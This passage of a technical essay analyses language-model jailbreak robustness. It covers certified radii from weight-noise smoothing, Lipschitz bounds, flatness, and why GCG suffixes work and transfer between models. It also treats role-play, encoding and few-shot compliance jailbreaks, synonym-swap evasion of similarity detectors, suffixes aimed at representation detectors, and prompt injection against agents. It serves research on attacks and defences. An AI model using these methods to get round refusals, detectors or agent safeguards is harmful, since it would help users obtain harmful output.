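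BERT-tiny's embeddings may differ in length from those of Qwen2.5-7B, whose basin Chen and colleagues measured, so we measure everything in units of an embedding's own length. For embeddings scaled to equal length, the average similarities that Jia and colleagues measured put a token's nearest neighbour at least 1.01 lengths away. For the certified radius to reach that far with p = 0.9, σ has to be about 0.79 lengths. In an embedding with 4,096 numbers, noise of that strength is about 50 times as long as the embedding. Half of the tokens had already stopped being the best match for their own noisy vectors when the noise was 14 times as long.

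One possible repair is to add noise only to the embedding matrix W. The proof requires noise only in the weights that a substitution changes, but Chen and colleagues add it to every weight in the model. A model with no noise in its later layers can probably tolerate a larger σ in W, which would increase the radius.

But the noise can't grow much before the model can no longer tell which token it is reading. If two tokens are 4σ apart, any guess from a noisy vector about which of the two it came from will be wrong at least 2.3% of the time, an error rate that a model might tolerate. For the certified radius to span the same 4σ, p has to exceed 0.99997, and showing that with 99% confidence takes about 145,000 trials without an unsafe answer. Adding noise lowers the required p but makes the tokens harder to tell apart. The bound is therefore most useful for pairs of tokens that the model has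 little need to distinguish.

As Chen and colleagues accept, these are mostly near-duplicates such as " hi" and "hi", which are of little use to an attacker.

### Can we write a suffix as a change of columns?

The theorem treats a substitution as a change to one column of W. It does not directly cover a suffix, because the original request has no tokens in the positions the suffix will occupy.

Suppose we first fill those positions after the request with twenty copies of a harmless placeholder. Changing W can then turn them into the suffix only if all twenty tokens in the suffix are the same, because every copy looks up the same vector. In the three-token vocabulary, overwriting the column for "ok" can turn "ok ok" into "okay okay" or "@@ @@", but not into "okay @@".

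We can solve this problem with twenty different placeholders that appear nowhere else in the request or the answer. Each placeholder has its own column, so we can overwrite that column with the embedding of the corresponding suffix token. If the suffix repeats a token, its placeholders receive the same embedding. Large vocabularies often contain suitable tokens, such as the reserved tokens with very short embeddings in gpt-oss.

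The repair has two drawbacks. First, the starting score p must now be measured on the request followed by twenty placeholders, and a model may behave strangely on tokens that rarely appeared in its training data. We would also need a separate measurement for each suffix length. The second and larger drawback is the size of the distances. If a placeholder's embedding is close to zero, its distance from any other token is roughly the length of that token's embedding. Twenty suffix tokens with embeddings of length 1 would then give a total distance of about 4.5, over a thousand times the radius of 0.0038.

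The proof doesn't require the placeholders to be real tokens, so we could also invent them by adding twenty columns to W and choosing starting vectors nearer to typical tokens. This would shorten the distances somewhat, but one starting vector can't be close to every token when nearly all the tokens are at right angles to one another.

Tied models, such as Gemma 2, need another fix because overwriting a column of W also changes their output layer. The analyst can give the model two separate copies of W without changing its answers, then alter only the input copy. Each copy also needs its own noise, so the analyst would have to remeasure the safety score with that noise.

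### The noisy model and the deployed model

Even a large certified radius would apply only to the smoothed score, not to the noise-free model that people use. The smoothed score is an average over the space of weights, and the noise-free model is a single point in that space, so changing its score leaves the average unchanged. The smoothed score could therefore be 0.99 even if the deployed model complies with the request.

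Flatness makes this less likely for ordinary requests. If the original model and its noisy copies have nearly the same benchmark scores, the average is a fair guide to the original. But we can't assume they also agree on adversarial suffixes, because GCG computes its gradients and tests its candidates on one set of weights. It selects suffixes that work on that model, whether or not they work on noisy copies. A suffix could succeed against the deployed model and fail against 99% of the copies around it without violating the bound.

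A developer could close this gap by deploying the noisy model. Before each conversation, the system would draw fresh noise and add it to the weights. If the safety score is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, the smoothed score would then be the probability that the user gets a safe response. The attacker must not learn the noise before choosing the input, or they could search for a suffix that works against that particular noisy model.

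Repeated attempts would weaken this protection. If a request has a 90% chance of a safe response on each attempt, and each attempt uses new noise, ten attempts will all be safe only 35% of the time. After a move of 0.003, the guaranteed score with σ = 0.003 is 0.61, and the guaranteed chance of ten safe responses falls to about 0.7%. Using the same noise for all conversations prevents these repeated draws, but then everyone is using one fixed model again, and the average over noise no longer describes it.

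### How much can the later layers amplify a change?

To prove something about the deployed model directly, we need a limit on how much its later layers can enlarge a change in the embeddings, such as a Lipschitz bound. A function has Lipschitz bound K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. If K were 10, replacing "ok" with "okay", whose embeddings are 1 apart, could change the model's output by at most 10.

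Transformers don't have such a bound for arbitrary input vectors because of self-attention, which combines information from different tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the standard version has no finite K if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. According to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), all existing upper bounds therefore apply only to inputs in a bounded region. Text always meets this condition because a vocabulary has a finite number of embeddings, which limits how long they can be. An attacker who sets the vectors directly can choose ones outside the region.

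*How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) found that the constant for self-attention also grows with the number of tokens, n. In the worst case it grows in proportion to √n, and on real data it grows at least as fast as the fourth root of n. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 therefore multiplies it by 10 in the worst case and by at least about 3.2 on real data. The paper calls this an obstruction to designing robust transformers without changing the architecture or fixing the input length.

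These results apply only to self-attention. A whole model stacks many layers, and small per-layer limits can multiply into a very large one. If each of 32 layers can double a change, together they can enlarge it about four billion times.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) controlled the limit throughout training by restricting the size of the weight matrices and modifying the architecture. The table gives their results for models with 145 million weights. Accuracy is the share of tokens in unseen internet text that the model predicted correctly.

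| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained tightly | 10 | 21.2% |
| Constrained loosely | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.4% |
| Ordinary training | none | 39.4% |

The tight bound cost nearly half of the model's accuracy. The loose bound cost nothing, but it is useless as a guarantee. Even for a distance of 0.0038, it only promises that the output will change by less than about 10²⁶¹. (These bounds use a root-mean-square norm instead of plain L2, which makes no practical difference at that size.)

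A model with a huge upper bound on its sensitivity may be much less sensitive than the bound allows. Newhouse and colleagues combined separate limits for all the parts of the model, as if every part could reach its limit at the same time. In practice, the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound stayed far from that extreme. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest number in its internal vectors was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is very hard, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere in a wide range below the bound.

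Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers that both classified about 45% of ordinary images correctly, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of about 7,619. The one with the lower bound was more robust, keeping its accuracy for longer as attacks got stronger.

However strongly the later layers amplify a change, smoothing with noise limits the slope of the score to at most about 0.4/σ. With σ = 0.003, a move of length D changes the smoothed score by at most about 133D. The theorem can therefore deal only with the first layer and still hold, but only because the noise limits the slope. Without the noise, the best comparable limit on the slope may be as weak as 10²⁶⁴.

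### Do fragile weights imply a harmful input?

Chen and colleagues also argue in the other direction, that if a small change to the weights makes a model unsafe, some change to its input must do so too. Their reason is that W is onto, meaning that every vector of d numbers is a weighted sum of W's columns. The original weights can therefore produce any vector that the altered weights would have produced, given a suitable input.

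The example of a model that complies only in a small disc around (1.3, 1) shows what such an input looks like. Moving the column for "ok" from (1, 1) to (1.3, 1) would make this model comply, so its weights are fragile. To get the same vector from the original W, we can use the input (1.6, −0.3, 0), meaning 1.6 parts "ok" minus 0.3 parts "okay":

1.6 × (1, 1) − 0.3 × (1, 2) = (1.3, 1)

Nobody can type this, because it isn't a one-hot vector, and the model still refuses all three real tokens despite its fragile weights.

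The algebra is correct as far as it goes. W is onto if it has full row rank, meaning that none of its d rows is a weighted sum of the others, and this is possible when there are more tokens than coordinates. W can't have full column rank, because V columns in d dimensions can't all be independent when V is larger than d. The same vector can therefore be written as infinitely many weighted sums of token embeddings, none of which has to be a single token. For example, about 0.267 times the embedding of "@@" minus 0.033 times the embedding of "okay" also gives (1.3, 1).

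The converse therefore applies to continuous robustness. If a small change to the first layer's weights can break a model, an attacker who controls the embedding vectors can break it too, but there may be no text that does. The construction also doesn't cover fragile weights in later layers, where a change may produce internal vectors that no change to the embeddings can reproduce.

### Is a flat region a sign of robustness?

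The bound reflects a more general idea, that a model in a flat region of weight space should resist attacks on its input. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) prove that flatness gives some protection close to the input where it is measured, but find that it can't guarantee protection farther away.

They define the sharpness of an image classifier at its last layer of weights, w. For one picture, it is

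κ = |w|² × |φ|² × [ŷ₁(1 − ŷ₁) + ŷ₂(1 − ŷ₂) + … ]

where φ is the vector entering that layer and ŷ₁, ŷ₂ and so on are the probabilities that the network gives to each class. A small κ means a flat region. The bracket depends only on confidence. With two classes at 50% each it equals 0.5, and at 99% and 1% it is about 0.02. If nothing else changes, the confident network is 25 times as flat, and it makes no difference whether the confident answer is right.

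Walter and colleagues measured sharpness at each step as an attack altered pictures. Sharpness rose to a peak, which they identify with the boundary where the network changes its answer, then dropped to nearly zero while the loss stayed high. The altered pictures had ended up in a very flat region, which they call the "Uncanny Valley", where the network gave wrong answers with high confidence.

They also made networks flatter by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors of up to 50. Along the path of an attack, the loss of the flattest networks stayed almost constant for a while and then rose sharply. Flatter networks had wider safe regions, but not wide enough to stop the attack from changing the answer. We should expect this, because multiplying these weights by one factor mostly makes the network more confident and hardly affects which class scores highest.

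By analogy, a chat model may refuse a plain request in one flat region and comply with the same request plus a suffix in another. Adding noise to the weights would change neither response, so the flatness around the refusal wouldn't show that the model is vulnerable to the suffix. The analogy is limited because Walter and colleagues tested only image classifiers. They also note that their argument for looking only at the last layer fails for transformers, because attention can add its own curvature.

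Chen and colleagues' theorem is compatible with this paper, which they reply to in an appendix. The theorem is local too, since it guarantees a safe majority only within the certified radius. It also avoids confusing confidence with correctness, because its starting point p is the safety score itself, averaged over noise of a definite size. A region where the model reliably complies therefore has a p near zero and gets no certificate. The theorem can't support the broader hope that a wide basin makes a model hard to jailbreak by any method.

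Older evidence is more favourable to flatness, but it depends on what researchers measure. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, compared many versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They attacked the pictures, changed the network's weights at random and recorded how much the loss on attacked pictures rose. A small rise means a flat region. Some of their results were:

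| Adversarial training | Error under attack | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.8% | 1.21 |
| With a method that seeks flat regions (Entropy-SGD) | 58.6% | 0.28 |
| With adversarial changes to the weights | 54.3% | 0.35 |
| With additional unlabelled pictures | 48.9% | 0.32 |

Flatter networks were generally more robust. Across all the models, flatness had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss under attack. However, the flattest network in the table was only the third most robust, so flatness doesn't fully explain robustness.

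The correlation fell to 0.27 when Stutz and colleagues measured flatness using ordinary pictures. This measurement is the closer parallel to the safety basin, because AdvBench requests have no adversarial suffixes. A model could keep refusing plain harmful requests under a lot of weight noise and still be easy to break with a suffix. A more informative test would attach suffixes first, search for new ones against each noisy model, and check whether the model still resists them. Even then, results from small image networks would be weak evidence that the same correlation holds in a chat model.

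Stutz and colleagues also changed the weights in the worst direction they could find. The loss rose quickly when these adversarial changes were 0.5% as long as each layer's weights, while the random changes they used were up to half as long as the weights. Flatness in adversarial directions correlated less strongly with robustness, at 0.54, perhaps because the measurement depends more on the size of the change. The large difference between random and adversarial directions fits with certified radii being short compared with the noise.

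Measures of flatness can also change without any change in robustness. Doubling the weights of certain layers in one of these networks reduced a common measure of curvature from 1,990 to 505, and halving them raised it to 7,936, while the error under attack stayed at 62.8%. Stutz and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling their weight changes to the size of each layer. The safety basin uses a fixed σ for the whole model, without that adjustment, so comparing the widths of two models' basins can be misleading.

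### When the number of tokens changes

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis also excludes changes to the input that alter its tokenization or the number of tokens. The distance D compares the old token with the new one at each position, so the positions in the two texts must match.

A typo can break this match. Misspelling "okay" as "okkay" adds only one letter, but a tokenizer without a token for the misspelling might split it into "ok" and "kay". That makes the message one token longer and shifts every later token by one position. If we compare the two messages position by position, nearly all the text after the typo appears to have changed.

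Placeholders can fix this for a suffix, because we know where the extra tokens go. They can also fix it for the typo, if we insert a placeholder in the right place. When a request is reworded, it's less obvious which tokens correspond. A translation can keep the whole meaning of a request while sharing almost no tokens with it, and the theorem doesn't specify which tokens in the two versions to compare.

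## What do jailbreaks in ordinary language show about distance?

Many jailbreaks are fluent text that a person could have written. They may add hundreds of tokens while still asking for the same thing, so they lie far outside any small radius around the original request. Two 2023 papers, both cited elsewhere as "Wei et al. (2023)", help explain why they work. *Jailbroken*, by Alexander Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. Zeming Wei and colleagues study examples placed in the prompt, and Chen and colleagues cite this second paper for the geometry of the embedding layer.

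### Two weaknesses in safety training

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. A jailbreak exploits competing objectives when it makes safety conflict with the other two goals. For example, a user can ask the model to begin its answer in an agreeable way. The model tends to follow this instruction because it is harmless, and a refusal would then be an improbable continuation. GCG searches for suffixes that produce the same kind of opening.

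A jailbreak exploits mismatched generalization when the input is outside what safety training covered but inside what the model learned from its much larger general training text. For example, a model may have learned from internet text how to read encoded messages, though nobody trained it to refuse harmful requests in that form.

To test these ideas, Alexander Wei and colleagues tried 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, and labelled each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or an unclear case. They didn't grade the answers for accuracy. The table gives the share of on-topic answers.

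| Input | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Asks for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Asks for a neutral greeting instead | 6% | 0% |
| Rules out typical refusal phrases | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Best combination for each model | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks works | 100% | 100% |

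The greeting and the reversed rules are controls that keep the form of an attack but remove the part that should create the conflict. Without that part, the attacks mostly stopped working. The sample is only 32 requests, so 22% is seven requests and 6% is two. The 100% in the last row also reflects 28 attempts per request. On a separate set of 317 requests, the researchers ran only the three best attacks, and at least one worked on 96% of requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

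Claude resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. It even refused a harmless request presented the same way. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand encoded requests, and 91% of its responses to them were unclear. Alexander Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models could become vulnerable in new ways, because they gain abilities that safety training doesn't cover.

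Results from 2026 only partly fit that prediction. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with 11 kinds of attack. The attacks raised the average rate of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7%. The rate was 35.7% for role-play and templates, and 32.8% for attacks that wrap the request in a structured format. It was only 12.0–14.9% for encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules and small alterations to the text.

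Maple and colleagues suggest that giving a request a legitimate-looking frame works better than disguising its text. But they can't tell whether the models recognised encoded requests as harmful or just failed to decode them. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses with an attack than without one, perhaps because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, as Claude v1.3 did with role-play.

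The automated judge adds uncertainty. On a set of responses that people had labelled, it flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. At those rates it would have flagged at least 37.9% of responses in the main test, but it flagged less than 19%, so its error rate there is unknown. The large gap between frames and encodings is more informative than the exact percentages.

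### Examples that weaken or strengthen refusal

Zeming Wei and colleagues also propose a defence in the same format as their attack, but with examples of refusal instead of compliance. The developer places these examples before the user's message, which makes the model more likely to refuse. Neither method changes the model's weights.

They tested the defence against adversarial suffixes that attackers had prepared without accounting for it. On Vicuna, the attack success rate fell from 60% to 12% with one example of a refusal and to 4% with two. When the attacker ran GCG with the examples already in place, the average success rate fell only from 65% to 40%.

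In their mixture theory, each example shifts the balance between a harmful and a safe source of text. Suppose the harmful source starts with a weight of 1%, and each example of compliance is ten times as probable under the harmful source as under the safe one. The odds of the harmful source start at 1 to 99 and each example multiplies them by ten, so its weight rises to about 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three. Examples of refusals lower the odds.

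If safety training had made the harmful source ten times less likely at the start, the attacker would need just one more example. This helps explain how a few examples can undo a lot of training. A real model doesn't contain two separate sources, so the calculation explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

Embedding distance, which this theory doesn't use, couldn't distinguish the attack from the defence, because it measures the size of a change but not its direction. The two can use the same questions, with answers of similar length, so both can be about equally far from the bare request even though the attack makes the model less safe and the defence makes it safer.

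### Close in meaning, far apart in embeddings

We can compare these inputs with a small edit using the placeholder method from the previous section. Suppose every token embedding has length 1 and the placeholders are close to zero. A frame that adds 200 tokens then has a total distance of √200, about 14.1, even though the request inside hasn't changed and a reader would recognise it immediately.

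Replacing "stop" with "start" in "How do I stop a fire?" reverses the question's purpose but changes only one embedding. The distance between the two versions is about 1.4 if the two tokens are at right angles to each other, like most pairs in the models that Jia and colleagues measured, and less if they are neighbours. This edit is therefore at least ten times closer to the original question than the frame is, even though the frame preserves the question.

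Chen and colleagues write that their bound mainly covers changes such as "substitution of semantically similar tokens". But the formula uses only the distance between embeddings, not their meaning, so swapping neighbours with opposite meanings, such as "East" and "West" in GPT2-medium, counts as a small change. Tokens with the same meaning, such as a word and its translation, can be far apart.

The inequality holds in all of these cases, but at a distance of 14.1 the score it guarantees is practically zero, both for a jailbreak and for a helpful set of refusal examples. A small distance guarantees some safety if it is within the certified radius, but it doesn't imply that the model should give the same answer. Sometimes a model should refuse one request and answer another that differs by a single token.

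### Would distances between whole sentences work better?

First-layer distances compare tokens one at a time, so a single vector for a whole text might work better. Sentence encoders produce such vectors, and many systems treat two texts as equivalent if the cosine similarity of their vectors is above a fixed threshold.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested one of these checks in a deployed system. It should have raised an alarm whenever a rewrite changed the meaning of an instruction, but it accepted all 56 rewrites that did, as well as all 15 faithful ones. Replacing "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" left the similarity at 0.96, and the alarm was set to go off only below 0.60.

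This happens partly because people can reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but often restate it by replacing most of the words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in wording with the original was about 0.72 for Frias's reversals and 0.06 for his full restatements. The reversals moved the sentence vector less in all 180 comparisons.

That comparison makes the encoders look worse than they are. When Frias compared reversals and restatements with similar overlap, the reversals moved the vector more in 29 of 36 cases. The best two of nine encoder configurations placed a paraphrase closer than a reversal 79–90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sentence vectors contain information about meaning, but differences in wording can outweigh it. Each condition had only ten pairs of texts.

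*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found something similar in models that match text with images. Adding "not" moved the text's vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction, but the similarity score reflected this shift poorly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) improved an encoder's handling of negation by training it on artificial examples.

Even a perfect measure of meaning wouldn't give a useful safety radius. It would put a plain request very close to the same request inside a role-play frame, yet the model refuses the first and may comply with the second, so refusal isn't guaranteed even at that small distance. First-layer embeddings have the opposite problem because they put the two requests too far apart for a guarantee to cover both.

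Sentence similarity can still help detect known attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that compares each prompt with a store of earlier jailbreaks. To try to evade the comparison, its developers replaced words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreaks, for up to 20 rounds. Only 232 fell below the similarity threshold, and 20 of those jailbroke the model. These 20 were 1.4% of the original set, compared with a success rate of 4.9% for jailbreaks without synonym swaps.

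The developers suggest that the swaps may have removed some of what made the jailbreaks work. But 20 of 232 is 8.6%, so the prompts that got past the comparison weren't especially weak. The lower overall rate may mostly show that synonym swaps rarely move a prompt far enough.

### Would distances in later layers work better?

The model's later layers are a more promising place to look, because by then the model has combined the tokens. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained simple classifiers to recognise harmful content from the vectors at each layer. Their accuracy rose from a low of 76% in the early layers to a peak of 93% in later ones.

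*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes that successful jailbreaks move a harmful request's internal vector towards those of harmless requests. If so, the vector's distance from the harmless ones could explain why the model complies.

However, later work found that a model can recognise harm without refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors at two positions in the prompt. Vectors at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, grouped by whether the model would refuse. Harmful requests that the model accepted tended to be near other harmful requests at the first position, but near harmless requests that it accepted at the second.

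To check that these were separate signals, Zhao and colleagues added each to the vectors of harmless requests and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness signal changed the model's answer from no to yes, but adding the refusal signal usually didn't, even though it can make the model refuse. Some jailbreaks therefore seem to suppress refusal while leaving the model's recognition of harm largely intact.

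Attacks differ in which of the model's signals they suppress. *HARC* (2026) found that a role-play attack suppressed only the refusal signal while the model read the prompt. An attack that hides the request in computer code suppressed both the refusal and harmfulness signals, so its prompts ended up close to harmless ones. Prompts from an automated rewriting attack had a weak harmfulness signal but an active refusal signal. A single distance to a "harmful" group would therefore not catch all of these attacks.

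A detector can still use these vectors effectively. Zhao and colleagues built one from the harmfulness signal in Qwen2, and it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, correctly classified 17.8% of them.

Attackers with access to the weights can target such a detector. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) examined suffixes optimised to move a model's vectors away from the refusal direction at layer 18. The vectors at that layer ended up between the harmful and harmless groups, in a region that few ordinary prompts occupy. By layer 32, the model's processing had moved them back towards the harmful group. A check at one layer could miss these suffixes, but one that looks for unusual positions or follows the vectors through several layers might catch them.

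Distances in later layers are therefore better evidence about an input the model has already processed, but they don't guarantee anything about inputs nobody has tried. To predict from the tokens alone how far a later vector can move, we would again need a useful limit on how much the layers amplify a change.

### Which explanation fits optimised suffixes?

GCG's method fits competing objectives most directly, because the opening it aims for in the model's reply makes a plausible continuation conflict with refusal. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) accordingly puts optimised prompts under competing objectives and encoded requests under mismatched generalization.

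There is some evidence for such a competition inside models. *SpecCloak* (2026) describes an earlier study by Deng and colleagues, which found that attention components related to continuing text compete with others related to safety. Zeming Wei and colleagues' defence also fits this explanation. If one example of a refusal is enough to defeat most prepared suffixes, the model can probably still recognise the request as harmful, and the example makes it more likely to refuse.

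But a string of gibberish is also unlike the requests that developers normally use in safety training, so mismatched generalization may contribute. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) concludes that both mechanisms probably work together in jailbreaks that use verse or stories. The same seems likely for suffixes, and success rates alone can't separate the effects of the two mechanisms.

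Mismatched generalization does involve a kind of distance from the texts used in safety training, but embedding distances don't measure it. A suffix can consist entirely of common tokens that the model has processed millions of times, yet combine and order them in an unfamiliar way. Embedding distances can't capture this because W gives each token the same column wherever it appears.

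## Why can one suffix work on many requests and many models?

GCG fits a suffix to particular requests and to the gradients of a particular model, but some suffixes also work on requests and models that were not used in the search. Researchers call a suffix universal if it works on many requests, and say it transfers if it also works on another model.

### One suffix for many requests

To build a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues ran GCG on 25 harmful requests at once. Each request has its own target opening, and the search looks for the single suffix s that makes the sum of the losses small:

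L(s) = −log p(y₁ | x₁ ⊕ s) − log p(y₂ | x₂ ⊕ s) − … − log p(y₂₅ | x₂₅ ⊕ s)

The finished suffix worked on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna-7B and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The Llama-2 rate was higher than the 56% achieved by suffixes that were each made for a single request and tested on that same request. The reason isn't obvious, because AutoPrompt used the same 25 training requests and did worse with Llama-2 on new requests (35%) than when it worked on one request at a time (45%).

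A suffix made from a single request can also work on some others, even though the loss doesn't reward this. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) tested 1,200 suffixes on 741 requests, using Google's Gemma 2 2B. Each suffix was made from a single request. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%.

### From one model to another

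GCG can also add up scores across models. It scores every token in the vocabulary, so if two models share a tokenizer, their scores can be added token by token, even if their embeddings are completely different. Suppose the gradients predict that swapping "ok" for "@@" will change the loss by −0.6 on the first model and +0.8 on the second, while swapping it for "okay" will change the loss by +0.2 and −0.5. The totals are +0.2 for "@@" and −0.3 for "okay", so "okay" is the better choice for attacking both. As Zou and colleagues point out, an attack that optimises embedding vectors can't combine models this way.

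They built suffixes on several Vicuna and Guanaco models, all open-weight, and tried them on commercial models with 388 new requests.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asks for an opening of "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
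| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row makes the attack look stronger than it is, because it allows four attempts per request and, for PaLM-2, the researchers checked eight answers per attempt. Even the single suffix did far better than a plain request on every model except Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspect that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that the success rate on other models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, although the loss on the source models didn't go back up. The later swaps presumably relied on details that only the source models had.

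Later studies found transfer much less dependable. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested 13 open models and got inconsistent results. Models trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers, were extremely hard to break even when the search ran on them directly. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers, such as Vicuna, were easy to break.

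The best figures for models from 2025 come from prompt injection, a problem related to jailbreaking. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) hid instructions in emails and other material that an AI agent reads during a task, and used GCG to find tokens that would make the agent obey them. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the hidden instruction. They built the attacks on Qwen3-4B, kept the cases that had worked on that model at least once, and tried them unchanged on other models.

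| Model | Attack built for one task | Attack built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Attacks built for many tasks were weaker on the source model but transferred better, which fits the overfitting that Zou and colleagues saw. The attacks kept a third or more of their success within the Qwen3 family but nearly always failed outside it.

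Suffixes don't always transfer between models of the same family either. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) trained one suffix on 22 requests and tested it on 22 others from different categories. On Gemma-2-2B it succeeded with 45.5% of the training requests and 31.8% of the new ones, and on Qwen3-1.7B with 45.5% and 59.1%. When the same suffixes were tried on related models, they succeeded 0% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, 9.1% on Gemma-1.1-2B, 9.1% on Qwen3-4B and 31.8% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each request accounts for 4.5 percentage points, so the small differences mean little, but the suffixes clearly transferred better to new requests than to other models.

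### Why do attacks on text transfer at all?

GCG suffixes sometimes work on models other than the one they were optimized on, even though GCG relies on a model's embedding matrix to choose tokens and every model learns its own. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses two networks that calculate the same thing in different coordinates to explain why different embeddings are less of an obstacle than they seem.

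The first network turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and then calculates a single output from them using a list of weights w:

f(x) = w·φ(x)

The second network replaces the first network's internal vectors φ(x) with Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights w with Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q cancels out, so the two networks give the same output for every input. Any text that breaks the first network therefore also breaks the second.

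Now suppose an attacker adds a vector δ to the internal vector. The first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ). For a δ of fixed length, the attack on the first network is strongest when δ points along w. If Q is a random rotation (possibly with a reflection), Qδ points in a random direction, and the share of the effect that survives is the cosine between that direction and w. Its average size is about

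√(2/(πH))

For H = 4,096, that is 1.2%. The sign is random, so half of the time the attack pushes the second network slightly in the wrong direction. The probability that the attack keeps at least a tenth of its strength, in either direction, is less than 3 in a billion.

The three-token vocabulary shows the same thing in two dimensions. Suppose a model complies if the last token is "@@" or if the vector in that position lies within 0.1 of (1.3, 1). We can make a second model by rotating everything a quarter turn and adjusting the later layers to match.

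| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| ok | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| okay | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| @@ | (5, 4) | (−4, 5) |
| Centre of the small disc | (1.3, 1) | (−1, 1.3) |

Typing "@@" breaks both models, because each one looks the token up in its own table. Adding (0.3, 0) to the vector for "ok" breaks only the first model, even though the distances between tokens are identical in both. In the second model, the result is (−0.7, 1), about 0.42 from the centre of the disc.

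The part of the theorem about text is true almost by definition, since two networks that compute the same function must respond the same way to every text. Real models compute different functions, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they differ by more than a rotation. So the theorem answers one objection to transfer, that each model has its own embeddings, but it can't explain why models from different developers would respond similarly to the same gibberish.

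### Testing vectors on other models

To test the other half, Gupta and colleagues optimised 80 vectors that, placed before a harmful request, would make a model comply. They did this for eight language models in three groups. Models in the same group use vectors of the same length, so the researchers could insert one model's attack vectors into another without converting them. In one group, which contained a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model, each vector had 4,096 numbers. The attack vectors were overwhelmingly ineffective on the other models in the group.

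This evidence is weaker than it seems because the attack was unreliable even on the model it was made for. Results varied a lot across five repetitions, and a weak attack can't transfer strongly. However, an experiment with image classifiers supports the same conclusion. In ten networks that differed only in their random seed, attacks on the pixels transferred well, while attacks on the internal vectors mostly didn't.

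Vector attacks do, however, transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights on three datasets and saved copies during training, for a total of 13 models including the original. Vector attacks transferred consistently among these models, often with no loss of effectiveness. For the same prompt, the internal vectors of any two of the 13 models had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different developers. Fine-tuning had hardly rotated the vectors, so a direction that was harmful in one copy was still harmful in another.

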